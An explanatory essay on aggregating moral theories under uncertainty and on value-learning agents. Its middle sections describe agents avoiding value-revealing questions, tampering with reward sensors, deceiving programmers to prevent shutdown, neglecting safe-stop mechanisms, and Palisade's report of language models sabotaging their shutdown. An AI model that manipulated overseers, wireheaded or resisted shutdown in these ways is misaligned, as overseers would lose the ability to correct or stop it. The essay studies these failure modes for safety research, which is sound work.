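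His example is a military commander taking aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction (A), bomb an ammunition factory (B), go in moderately armed (C) or go in heavily armed (D).

| Theory | Ranking | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | ABCD | 5/16 | 5/20 |
| Partialist consequentialism | DABC | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| Mild non-consequentialism | DACB | 3/16 | 3/20 |
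| Moderate non-consequentialism | BCDA | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | CDBA | 1/16 | 5/20 |

The Simpson–Kramer method, a simple Condorcet method, picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. Before the change in credence it picks D, which loses to C by 4/16. Afterwards it picks B, whose worst defeat is by 2/20, even though the only theory that gained credence ranks D above B. The Borda winner changes from A to D, which that theory ranks above A. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet method violates the voting version of this condition, so using a different Condorcet method would not help.

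### Computing the score

The person takes an option's Borda score on each theory (the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it), multiplies it by her credence in that theory and adds up the results. She chooses the option with the highest total.

Subtracting the options above matters when there are ties. If we counted only the options below, a theory that ranks ABC would hand out 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 points, but one that puts A first and ties B with C would hand out only 2, and would have less influence for no good reason. With the subtraction, every theory's scores sum to zero. (MacAskill and colleagues later suggest a further correction, which stretches the scores of theories with ties until their variance matches that of the others.)

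In the next example, a runaway train is heading for five people. Sophie can do nothing (A), flick a switch to divert the train towards one person (B), or push a large man in front of it (C). Under simple Kantianism, B and C are equally wrong.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.4 | B, C, A | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Simple Kantianism | 0.3 | A, then B and C tied | 2 | −1 | −1 |
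| Sophisticated Kantianism | 0.3 | A, B, C | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.9 |

Sophie flicks the switch. In the judge's case the same calculation gives 0.68 for the retrial, −0.08 for acquittal and −0.60 for conviction.

Other scoring rules also satisfy Updating Consistency, but only the Borda score satisfies Cancellation as well. Cancellation requires a tie between all the options whenever the person thinks that, in every pair, each option is equally likely to be the better one. Someone split evenly between the rankings ABC and CBA must therefore be indifferent between all three options, although B looks like a natural compromise. MacAskill and colleagues reply that preferring B would be a kind of risk aversion, and that their default rule for theories that assign numerical values to options is risk-neutral.

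### Adding options

The Borda score violates independence when it aggregates theories, just as it does with voters, and two theories are enough to show this. With credence 0.6 in a theory that ranks A over B and 0.4 in one that ranks B over A, A wins by 0.2 to −0.2. If C is added and the theories rank the options ABC and BCA respectively, A scores 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, B scores 0 + 0.8 = 0.8, and B wins. C finishes last with −1.2, and both theories rank it below B.

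Under the range rule, adding an option C that nobody would choose can reverse the choice between A and B only if C is bad enough on the first theory. Under the Borda score, C can be almost as good as B, for example the same action with a pound wasted. Each such copy of B widens B's lead over A on the second theory and leaves A's lead on the first unchanged. If the first theory has credence p, adding m slightly worse copies of B makes B win when m + 1 exceeds p/(1 − p). At a credence of 0.99, that takes ninety-nine copies.

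Adding exact duplicates of an option can also change the result. Suppose Sophie can flick the switch left or right, and every theory treats the two directions alike. A's total then rises to 0.6 while the total for each direction stays at 0.5, so she should now do nothing.

MacAskill and colleagues fix this by putting a measure on the options. Each option gets a size, the sizes add up to 1, and an option's Borda score becomes the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it. Suppose Sophie's three options have size one third each. If the switch option is then split into flicking left and flicking right, with size one sixth each, nothing changes and B still wins.

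This fully solves the problem only for exact duplicates. In the example with two theories, suppose A and B each have size one half, and B is then split into B and a slightly worse version C, each of size one quarter. A still scores 0.10, but B's score rises from −0.10 to 0.15 because both theories rank C below it, so B wins. With the measure, such copies can never add more to B's score than the half they share with it, so they can't overturn a credence of three quarters or more. Without a measure, they could overturn any credence short of certainty.

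Removing an option can also change which of the others is chosen. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a manager choosing between three job applicants, with credence 0.3 in a theory that ranks them ABC, 0.3 in one that ranks them BCA and 0.4 in one that ranks them CAB. C gets the job, but if A withdraws, B gets it instead. They are unsure how serious this problem is. They say it would be reasonable to avoid it by scoring over all conceivable options, but they tentatively prefer to score only the options in each decision, because nobody could work out scores for all of them.

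### Tarsney's and Carr's criticisms

Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that the Borda score treats theories that only rank options as if they also assigned them numerical values. He also doubts that any natural measure on options would keep irrelevant facts about the situation from affecting the answer. He proposes a Condorcet method called the uncovered set, which permits any option that no other option covers. Option A covers option B if A beats B head to head and also beats every option that B beats.

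In the example with two theories, A beats both B and C, so the rule permits only A, and adding C makes no difference. The rule also does better than one might expect in the commander's case. The permitted options change from A, B and D to A, C and D, so the third choice of the theory that gained credence is replaced by its first. Tarsney claims only that the rule mostly avoids MacAskill's objection. The rule's drawback is that it often leaves the choice open. With the three job applicants, B beats C, C beats A and A beats B, so no applicant covers another and the manager may hire any of them.

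In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Jennifer Carr questions whether anyone should believe a theory that only ranks options. Such a theory can rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it can't represent the bombing as much worse than giving one dollar less. Carr finds this absurd. The Borda scores for the three options are 2, 0 and −2, so the gap between the two donations is the same as the gap between the smaller donation and the bombing. According to Carr, voting rules either discard information that some theories contain or invent information that others lack.

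She suggests that many theories which seem only to rank options really have rough numbers, which can be represented by a set of value functions instead of a single one. She admits that her approach rules out very little for a theory with no numerical information at all. She is also drawn to avoiding comparisons between theories altogether by having a person assign probabilities directly to how choice-worthy an option is, whatever the true theory may be. The person then has to judge for themselves how much is at stake.

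### Who writes the list of options

Voters can exploit the Borda score by misreporting their rankings. MacAskill and colleagues dismiss this worry for moral theories because a theory can't misreport its ranking, and a person who misstates it deceives only herself.

That answers the problem of false reports, but somebody still has to decide what counts as one option and how large each option is. A person who sincerely wants to do right has no reason to bias those decisions, though she may do so by accident. This is less reassuring if an interested party draws up the list, or if the options are a learning program's policies, since endlessly many of them are nearly identical.

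Suppose the household robot's list of policies contains only cooking and washing, each followed by switching off. The Borda score then favours whichever candidate has more credence. Now add nine policies in which the robot washes, then stands idle for one to nine turns before switching off. Each idle turn lowers both rewards by 0.05 points, so all nine are worse than plain washing on both, but the washing reward ranks them all above cooking. A robot that is 90 percent sure its owner wants cooking would now wash the floor, even though it has not touched a lever or learned anything about her.

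## Agents that profit from choosing their own values, 2010 to 2017

Moral philosophers mostly treat a person's credences as fixed while she chooses, but a program that learns its values by acting in the world can change its credences. Around 2010, a few researchers began to work out when such a program would gain from doing so. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed an early design. It gives the agent "a pool of possible utility functions" (quoted in *Value learning*), which serve as candidate rewards. Each has a probability that depends on what the agent has seen and done so far.

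*Value learners & wireheading* explains how Dewey's agent chooses an action. The agent considers every possible future record of its observations and actions, and scores each one with the credences it would hold if that future occurred. It then picks the action with the highest expected score. The household robot does the same when it applies its final credences to the whole run. The rule doesn't specify how the credences should respond to events, so a lever could change them.

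### Cake or Death

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes how an agent that learns its values by asking people questions could steer the result through its questions alone. It can choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or use words in a sense they don't share. It can also choose its examples. People tend to react differently to the two standard versions of the trolley problem, so an agent that generalizes from simple cases could ask about whichever version leads to the values it prefers.

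His main example takes its name from an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent assigns probability one half to each of two candidate reward functions. Cake gives a point for every cake the agent bakes, and Death gives a point for every person it kills. The agent can bake one cake or kill three people. Before acting, it can ask which reward function is correct, and the answer will remove its uncertainty.

The agent can go wrong through a simple design error, which Armstrong calls the naive Cake or Death problem, in which it judges its future acts by its present credences. If it asks, half the time it will hear "cake" and bake one, which is worth 0.5 by those credences. The other half of the time it will hear "death" and kill three people, which is worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, while killing three people without asking is worth 1.5. The agent avoids asking because the answer might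 make its later self act on different values. A designer can make this error just by conditioning the probability that a candidate is correct on the action instead of on the resulting world.

Without the error, the agent scores the cake at 1 after hearing "cake" and the deaths at 3 after hearing "death". Asking is then worth 2, so the agent asks.

But suppose the agent has worked out from earlier observations that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its credences stay at one half and it kills three people for 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong calls this the sophisticated version. If the agent could make three cakes or one death instead, it would score 3 after asking, and it would give up almost 1.5 points to hear the answer.

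| How the agent scores the outcome | What it expects to hear | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present credences | Either answer, equally likely | 1 | 1.5 |
| By its credences at the end | Either answer, equally likely | 2 | 1.5 |
| By its credences at the end | "Cake" | 1 | 1.5 |
| By its credences at the end | "Death" | 3 | 1.5 |

The equation in Armstrong's earlier post *Value loading*, which a draft of Dewey's paper partly inspired, avoids the naive problem but not the sophisticated one.

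### Conservation of expected ethics

There is something odd about an agent that is sure the answer would be "cake" and still gives Death a credence of one half. Looking at a tossed coin leaves a learner's expected credences where they were, and Armstrong requires the same of everything the agent does. Write P(i) for the agent's present credence in candidate i and P′(i) for its later credence. For every candidate i and every action a,

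E[ P′(i) | a ] = P(i)

He calls this condition conservation of expected ethics, and an earlier forum version, *Cake or death*, calls it conservation of expected correctness. An agent that meets the condition can still learn from answers it can't predict. The sophisticated agent breaks it, because asking would raise its expected credence in Cake from one half to 1.

Under this condition, the zero points of the candidate rewards no longer matter. But the condition does not stop all steering, as Armstrong shows with a statement that mixes values and facts.

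The agent can now make three of one thing or one of the other. It doesn't yet know which is the easy one, but it will find out before it has to act. If it learns nothing about values, it makes three of whichever is easy, for an expected 1.5. If asking would reliably bring the answer "the moral option is the hard one", the agent would then make one of the hard thing, for 1, so it prefers not to ask. If the answer would instead be "the moral option is the easy one", it would strongly prefer to ask. Yet the condition holds, because Cake and Death are symmetrical and the expected credence in each is one half whether or not the agent asks.

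No fixed normalization would help here. If a cake is worth c points and a death d points, asking yields (c + d)/2 on average, while not asking yields at least 3(c + d)/4. Adding constants to the rewards raises both values by the same amount. The gain comes from the link between which candidate wins and which is easy, and a scale chosen in advance can't account for that link.

Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition. It must hold given any fact h:

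E[ P′(i) | h, a ] = P(i | h)

If asking would make the agent certain of Cake whenever death is the easy option, it must already be certain of Cake conditional on death being easy. Once it learns which option is easy, it will produce one unit of the hard option whether or not it asked, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question. An agent that meets this condition and scores outcomes by its final credences never gains by avoiding free information about values, facts or both, but it still seeks information that would improve its decisions.

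Armstrong did not know how to build one. In a footnote, he suggested starting with initial probabilities for the candidates and for factual statements, then normalizing them until the equations hold. This would rescale probabilities, whereas the range and Borda rules rescale the values that candidates assign. He was unsure whether this could work in general and whether it would be vulnerable to outliers or extreme values. In another footnote, he conceded that the condition may be too strong to be useful unless the designer restricts which facts it covers.

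The original condition may also be too weak. In *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (2016), Armstrong lists things that an agent learning from human answers could do without violating it. The agent could ask casually or emphatically, or it could build a robot that randomly rewires people to give one answer or the other. In Cake or Death, a fair random rewiring would be worth 2 to the agent, the same as an honest question with an unknown answer. Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's post, pointed out that philosophers already had roughly this condition, which Frank Arntzenius had called Weak Desire Reflection in 2008.

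### A chess program that loses on purpose

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) turned the original condition into a restriction on what an agent may do. Wireheading means tampering with the reward sensor. The agent in the paper treats each reward reading as evidence about the true utility function, so it could steer between candidate utility functions by tampering with the sensor.

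In their example, an agent playing chess has two hypotheses about what outcomes are worth. Under the first, which has credence two thirds, a loss is worth −1. Under the second, which has credence one third, a loss is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent can lose deliberately and set its sensor to read 1. Only the second hypothesis is consistent with a reading of 1 after a loss, so the agent becomes certain of that hypothesis and values the loss at 1, more than the 0 it would have assigned to a neutral position.

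Everitt and Hutter have the agent make two predictions of the next reading, one from its model of the world, which includes the sensor, and one from its credences in the utility functions. After a loss with a rigged sensor, the model predicts a reading of 1 with certainty, while the credences give it a probability of one third. The agent may take only actions after which the two predictions match. Everitt and Hutter prove that any such action leaves the expected credence in each utility function unchanged. The agent then compares actions using its present credences. Under these, a loss is worth −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

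They also tested this in a small simulation with twenty states and ten utility functions. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state in which the sensor showed its maximum value. Under most settings, the restriction allowed the other agent to choose only states in which the sensor was accurate.

Everitt and Hutter's proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It also assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor reports reward accurately, and they only sketch how a designer might arrange that. They warn that an agent that simply maximizes expected utility by its current credences at every step would try to avoid learning so that its later selves kept similar goals, as in the naive Cake or Death problem.

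### Matching the peaks of two utility functions

Another approach allows the agent's goal to change and adjusts how much the change is worth to the agent. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) study the simplest case, a shutdown button. The agent uses one utility function for normal work and switches to another if the programmers press the button. The second function gives it c points for shutting down and fewer for anything else. The size of c doesn't affect the agent's behavior once it has seen the press, but it can strongly affect what the agent does beforehand.

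Suppose normal work is worth 10 points, the programmers have an even chance of pressing the button, and the agent gets c points if they press it. The agent can deceive them and cut that chance to 10 percent, but this reduces the value of normal work by one point. Deception yields an expected 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c points, against 5 + 0.5c for honest work, so the agent gains by deceiving whenever c is below 7.75. If the agent can instead give up the same point to raise the chance of a press to 90 percent, it gains by doing so whenever c is above 10.25. Between the two thresholds, the agent does neither. As the points lost to manipulation shrink, both thresholds move closer to 10.

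Soares and colleagues therefore set c equal to the most that the agent could get from normal work. This normalization chooses the zero point of one utility function so that both have the same maximum, and it works in this simple model.

A fixed shutdown reward stops working when the agent's prospects change. If the agent wins a lottery and expects 30 points from normal work, it has reason to prevent a shutdown worth 10. If a setback leaves it expecting 2, it has reason to seek shutdown, and may misbehave to frighten someone into pressing the button. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the same failure when a designer rescales two utility functions to give equal expected value, which works "for a single moment, but not much longer".

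### Compensation

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) had already proposed an adjustment that depends on the agent's situation. Armstrong imagined someone ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A clever AI would take control of the detonator first, but it would have no reason to do this if it valued being blown up exactly as much as continuing to operate. Armstrong wanted to make the AI indifferent in this way without having to understand its goals.

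In his scheme, a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, triggers the explosives with high probability. For each possible history up to X, the designer adjusts the utility of every world in which X occurs, subtracting the AI's expected utility across those worlds and adding its expected utility if X does not occur. If the AI expects 100 points when X doesn't occur and 5 when it does, every world with X loses 5 points and gains 100. The AI then expects 100 either way, and its preferences among worlds with X don't change.

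In 2015 Armstrong extended the idea to an agent that switches from a utility function u to another one, v. When the switch happens, the agent's utility changes as follows:

u → v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u)

Here u→v is the event that the switch goes through. A random process has a minute chance of permanently blocking the signal, and u→u is the event that it does. The first correction subtracts what the agent expects to get from v, and the second adds what it would have expected from u if nothing had changed. Together, these corrections are the agent's compensation.

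Given that the switch happens, the expected value of v − E(v | u→v) is zero. That leaves E(u | u→u), which doesn't depend on what v is or how easy v is to satisfy. Before the switch, the agent therefore pursues u as if it would keep u forever. After the switch, the corrections are constants, so it pursues v.

In Cake or Death, the undecided agent expects 1.5 points. If it asks and hears "cake", it expects 1 from baking, and the compensation subtracts 1 and adds 1.5. If it hears "death", it expects 3 from killing, and the compensation subtracts 3 and adds 1.5. Asking is worth 1.5 whatever the answer, so the agent has no reason to avoid the question. But it also has no reason to ask when it doesn't know the answer, whereas an uncompensated agent would gain half a point by asking. Armstrong accepts this. A designer could add a preference for learning, which would upset the balance, but he thinks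 the designer could estimate precisely by how much.

Compensation therefore amounts to a zero point that the designer recalculates at the moment of change to account for everything that has happened by then, which a normalization fixed in advance can't do.

### The wristband robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke sort methods of this kind by three goals. A designer may want a reward that depends on some event without giving the agent a motive to influence it, an agent that behaves as if some event could never happen, or an agent that changes smoothly from one reward to another. They illustrate all three with a robot that works at a concert venue.

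The robot decides at the entrance who gets a wristband marked "18 and over". Half the visitors are adults, and judging age by appearance is right two times out of three. The robot loses a point each time it asks for identification. When it doesn't ask, a human checks the visitor's age one percent of the time. If the robot was wrong, the human corrects the mistake and the robot loses a point. Later the robot works at the bar, where it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without.

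The agent expects 149/300 of a point per visitor (about 0.50) if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and 99/100 if it gives them to everybody. It therefore gives everybody a wristband and sells more drinks.

Compensation at the end of the entrance shift cancels the reward the robot expects to earn at the bar, so only the penalties at the entrance still influence how it hands out wristbands. The robot loses an average of 1/300 of a point per visitor if it judges by appearance and 1/200 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it judges by appearance. At the bar it serves whoever has a wristband, as the designers intended.

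Armstrong and O'Rourke make the robot behave as if a human will always check by counting its reward only in the cases where a human does check. In other methods, they tie the reward to an event the robot cannot influence, such as whether the visitor would have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for identification.

They admit that compensation is fragile, because an agent that deleted the correction would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggest cancelling slightly less than all of the new reward, so that the agent would lose reward by deleting the correction. The uncancelled reward would also give it a slight motive to steer, which is presumably why they say only that the agent is likely to behave as intended.

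### What the agent stops caring about

An agent with full compensation has no reason to maintain the mechanism that changes its goals. Soares and colleagues imagine one that is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It will not spend even the slightest effort on making the machines stop safely when someone presses the shutdown button. Suppose that leaving out the stop function gains 0.01 points on normal work and makes shutdown 1,000 points worse. The compensation then rises by 1,000.01, so the agent comes out 0.01 ahead even if someone presses the button. The same reasoning applies when it builds other agents or rewrites its own code. Arbital's *Utility indifference* attributes the problem to the minus sign in the correction and advises readers to "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

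Soares and colleagues thought that Armstrong's own version avoided this failure but made agents take bad gambles. Armstrong, however, conceded that his agent might not preserve its machinery for updating values and might create subagents without it. He hoped a small tweak would fix this.

Armstrong also conceded that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now. For example, an agent that will soon switch from baking cakes to protecting paintings would burn every painting it could to bake one cake slightly sooner. He called this a feature of the setup, since indifference requires it, but allowed that it may still be undesirable. The agent can also defeat its present goal by waiting. If it could gain 10 points by acting today or 11 by acting next week, after its values have changed, it waits, and by next week it no longer cares about gaining those points.

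The way the designer calculates the compensation also matters. In another example from Soares and colleagues, normal work is worth 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so an agent that just watches the coin expects 5. But the agent can build an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of normal work, given no press, is 10. The agent receives that amount as compensation after tails, so it builds the arm and gets 10 points however the coin lands. More generally, such an agent will take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

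This fault seems easier to repair. Armstrong's 2010 definition compares only worlds with the same history up to the random event. If the coin has already landed tails, normal work is worth nothing in any of those worlds, so the compensation is zero and a plan to build the arm is worth 5 again. Soares and colleagues also thought a different kind of conditional reasoning might fix the fault. They considered the neglect of the shutdown mechanism much harder to fix, because compensating the agent for harm to its later goal is central to the method.

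### Later attempts and replies

Arbital, an online encyclopedia, describes several attempts to do without compensation. One gives the two utility functions fixed weights, say 0.75 for normal work and 0.25 for shutdown, whatever the real chance of a press. The agent then has no reason to change that chance, but it may tie the button to events it can't control. If an asteroid is approaching, for example, it commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid then always misses in the worlds without a press, which carry three quarters of the weight. This strategy is possible because each utility function applies only to the worlds in which the button is in the matching position. A household robot with fixed weights couldn't use it, because it would apply both rewards to every run.

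Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed having the agent reason as if something outside the world had set the button, which removes the connection with the asteroid. Arbital records a suspicion that such an agent would still misbehave, because it might assign a very low probability to the world it is in.

Laurent Orseau and Armstrong had more success with a narrower problem, how to interrupt a reinforcement learner without teaching it to avoid interruptions. Q-learning, a standard method, already allows this because it rates each situation by the best action available there, so an interruption doesn't lower the rating. Another method, Sarsa, rates situations by what actually happened next and may learn to avoid those that lead to interruptions, but a simple change corrects this. Their result covers only agents that can't modify themselves.

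Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems suggesting that agents which satisfy some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even to their own detriment. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* offers an intuitive reason. Designers want an agent that never spends resources to get the button pressed or keep it unpressed. An agent that maximizes expected utility will behave this way reliably only if it values the two outcomes exactly equally, and a slight improvement to either one breaks the tie. The desired behaviour therefore looks more like having neither a preference nor indifference between some outcomes. Armstrong's *Corrigibility thoughts I* criticizes indifference for a different reason, which is that before the agent's utility function changes, the agent doesn't care about its possible future utilities.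 He argues that it must care at least a bit about every one of those utilities, unless extra options can reduce its expected utility.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* still treats the problem as open. Its writers regret naming it after a shutdown button, because their question was how an agent could learn people's preferences without manipulating people into stating preferences that are easy to satisfy. Workshops on the problem, including one or more attended by an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, produced no really good idea.

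Readers disputed this account in the comments on *Why corrigibility is hard and important* (2025). One argued that the 2015 results cover only agents that maximize expected utility, and that the arguments for this restriction are weak. Another pointed to newer proposals for agents that do maximize expected utility. A third doubted that the theory describes language models. When the nonprofit Palisade Research found models sabotaging their own shutdown, the researcher Neel Nanda reported that the behaviour disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing the task. A Palisade employee replied that some models had resisted even after such explicit instructions, and had resisted more often when the instructions were moved from the user's prompt to the developer's.

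## Variance normalization and the comparison of methods, 2013 to 2020

Compensation adjusts only the constants in an agent's utility functions, so an assistant that tries to serve several candidate functions at once still needs a rule for scaling them relative to each other. Owen Cotton-Barratt had argued since 2013 for equalizing their variance. His 2020 paper with William MacAskill and Toby Ord, *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compares six rules and tentatively reaches the same conclusion. Stuart Armstrong worked on the problem with all three but ranked the methods differently.

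### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the rules by a principle of equal say, which requires theories with equal credence to have equal influence over what a person does. They want to prevent extreme theories from dominating her decisions. Suppose she is 99.9999 percent sure of utilitarianism and gives the rest of her credence to a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both theories put the same value on a life, her tiny credence in the second view is enough to forbid her from lying even to save billions of people.

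Sepielli's objection that nobody can be unfair to a theory still has some force here. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say bears on how the theories really compare, but they think it could justify overriding even a true comparison that would let fanatical theories dominate the decision.

Besides the range rule, which Lockhart applied to moral theories, they consider two rules suggested by its critics. The mean-max rule comes from Sepielli's question about the best and the average option. Sen's sum rule amounts to equalizing the gap between the average and the worst option, so they call it mean-min. They add three rules of their own, which equalize the variance, the average distance from the median option (median deviation), or the average gap between two options (mean difference).

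They test the rules on four types of theory, which ten options are enough to illustrate. All the values run from 0 to 1.

- Top-heavy: nine options are worth 1 and one is worth 0.
- Bottom-heavy: one option is worth 1 and nine are worth 0.
- Bipolar: five options are worth 1 and five are worth 0.
- Outlier: one option is worth 1, eight are worth 0.5 and one is worth 0.

The table gives the gap between each theory's best and worst options after normalization, in units that make the bipolar gap 1.

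| Rule | Top-heavy | Bottom-heavy | Bipolar | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean-max | 5 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean-min | 0.56 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1 | 2.24 |
| Mean difference | 2.78 | 2.78 | 1 | 2.78 |
| Median deviation | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The bottom-heavy theory is the top-heavy one turned upside down, but the mean-max rule gives the top-heavy theory nine times the gap. This rule favours theories that a random choice would nearly satisfy, and the mean-min rule has the opposite bias. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both rules because they see no reason to treat a rare disaster differently from a rare triumph.

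They reject the range rule because it gives too much power to bipolar theories, which put every option into one of two classes. Suppose someone has 1 percent credence in an absolutist theory that classes every option as permissible or forbidden. The rest of her credence is in a form of utilitarianism whose values range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and she could save her family of four by lying. On the absolutist theory, lying loses the whole range, which counts for 0.01 when weighted by her credence. On the utilitarian theory, saving her family gains four lives out of a range of twenty billion, which counts for about 0.0000000002. Under the range rule, she must therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in the absolutist theory is only one in a hundred million. The absolutist theory would also outweigh the utilitarian one in nearly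 every other decision she faces.

The other three rules reduce the influence of bipolar theories and treat mirror images alike. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find no clear intuitive reason to prefer any one of the three.

All six rules agree when two candidates assign the same set of values to the options in a different order. Armstrong (2017), in *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*, gives a reason to accept their answer. One can treat the two candidates as a single utility function, with uncertainty about which option leads to which result. Ordinary expected utility handles this uncertainty, and it gives the same answer as weighting the two functions by their credences and adding them. Cotton-Barratt suspected in a comment that matching up the options differently would change the recommendation, but Armstrong replied that it would not. The argument doesn't establish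 which rule to use for candidates whose values have different distributions.

### Distance from indifference

A theory that values all options equally has no influence on a choice. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore suggest measuring a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory of that kind.

With two options, we can plot each theory as a point on a graph, with the value it gives option A on the horizontal axis and the value it gives option B on the vertical axis. The indifferent theories lie on the diagonal, where the two values are equal. The paper uses three theories as an example.

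| Theory | Value of A | Value of B | Distance from the diagonal | Standard deviation | A and B after variance normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | −4 | 1 | 3.54 | 2.5 | −2.5 and −0.5 |
| T₂ | 3 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 2.5 and 4.5 |
| T₃ | 4 | 1 | 2.12 | 1.5 | 3.5 and 1.5 |

The nearest point on the diagonal gives both options the theory's average value. For T₁ that point is (−1.5, −1.5). Each distance in the table is √2 times the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. With n options the factor is √n. The paper's proof omits this factor, which is harmless as long as every theory covers the same options. Giving the theories equal influence therefore means giving them equal variance. On the graph, each point moves directly towards or away from the diagonal until its standard deviation is 1, and the average of its two values does not change.

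The result depends on how we measure distance. Let x₁, …, xₙ be a theory's values and a be the value that an indifferent theory gives to every option.

- Ordinary straight-line distance is the square root of Σ(xᵢ − a)². It is smallest when a is the mean, and it leads to the variance rule.
- The sum of the separate differences, Σ|xᵢ − a|, is smallest when a is the median. It leads to the median-deviation rule.
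- The largest single difference, max|xᵢ − a|, is smallest when a is halfway between the best and worst values. It then equals half the range, so it leads to the range rule.

All three distances are the same for a theory and its mirror image, so the argument excludes the mean-max and mean-min rules. It doesn't show which of the remaining rules is best, and the three distances belong to an infinite family. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it is the only one in the family that treats every direction in the space alike. They admit that this preference is partly mathematical taste and that the argument is not enough on its own.

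### Voting power

Their second argument uses an idea from the study of elections. A voter's power is the probability that her vote decides the result if every combination of the other votes is equally likely. For a moral theory, the equivalent of casting a vote is receiving a tiny amount of extra credence.

Suppose the other theories together rank option B above option A, and we give extra credence p to a theory that ranks A above B by a gap of g. This adds about p × g to A's side, so the choice flips if B's lead was smaller than that. If we know nothing about the other theories, every small lead is about equally likely, so the chance of a flip is proportional to g. A theory's voting power is this chance averaged over all pairs of options, so it is proportional to the theory's average gap between two options. Giving theories equal voting power therefore leads to the mean-difference rule.

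Some decisions matter more than others under a given theory. For a utilitarian, whether a million people die matters more than whether someone gets a pinprick. If a theory values option A above option B by g, changing the choice from B to A produces a gain of g by that theory's measure. The chance of this change is also proportional to g, so the expected gain is proportional to g². The average squared gap between two options is twice the variance of the theory's values, so giving theories equal expected gains means giving them equal variance.

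Measuring these gains already requires a common scale. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues deal with this circularity by requiring that the same scale be used to measure the gains and to determine the choice. They prove that only the variance rule meets this requirement.

The proof relies on ignorance about the other theories. For example, swapping the options' labels must not change any probabilities, and the chance that one option is available must not depend on which others are. A designer who has only the cooking and washing rewards to combine already knows where they disagree and by how much, so the theorem describes an average over situations that mostly can't arise for that designer.

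Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that the variance rule is the best of the statistical rules because it follows from what they consider the most natural version of each argument. Ecoffet and Lehman later used a form of the rule in trained agents.

### Resistance to lying

Cotton-Barratt also claimed that the variance rule discourages lying. Armstrong reports in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the rule resists strategic distortion "in a certain sense" if a utility function doesn't "know" what the others will be. Armstrong adds that he did not fully understand the point.

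The voting-power argument suggests why the claim might be true. Suppose a voter's real values are u and she reports v. The gaps in v determine how likely she is to flip each choice, and the gaps in u determine how much she gains when she does. Her expected gain is therefore proportional to the covariance of u and v. The variance rule fixes the variance of v, so the covariance is largest when v has the same shape as u, and she does best to report honestly. The range rule fixes only the extremes of v, so she does best to report 1 for every option she values above the average and 0 for every option below it.

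This reasoning applies to a voter with a very small share of the total weight, but Ann in the earlier example has weight 0.6. She values A at 1, B at 0.6 and C at 0. She knows that Ben, with weight 0.4, values one option at 1 and the others at 0, but not which one. If she is honest, the variance rule picks B when B is Ben's favourite and A otherwise. If she claims B is worth 0 to her, the rule always picks A, her favourite.

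### Narrow and broad normalization

All these rules compute an average or a spread over a set of options. A narrow rule uses the options in the decision at hand, as Lockhart's did, while a broad rule fixes the scale once, using all the decisions a person might face.

When there are only two options, a narrow rule preserves only which one each theory prefers. In the example with T₁, T₂ and T₃, the gap between A and B was 5, 1 and 3 points before normalization and 2 points for all three afterwards. Any such rule therefore turns a choice between two options into a vote weighted by credence. These votes can form a cycle, in which one option beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this with the following case.

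| Option | Theory R (credence 0.4) | Theory S (credence 0.3) | Theory T (credence 0.3) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

Between A and B, B ranks higher under theories R and T, so it wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Between B and C, C ranks higher under R and S, so it also wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Between C and A, A ranks higher under S and T, so it wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The person would therefore swap A for B, B for C and C for A, and if she paid a little for each swap, she would end up with A again and less money.

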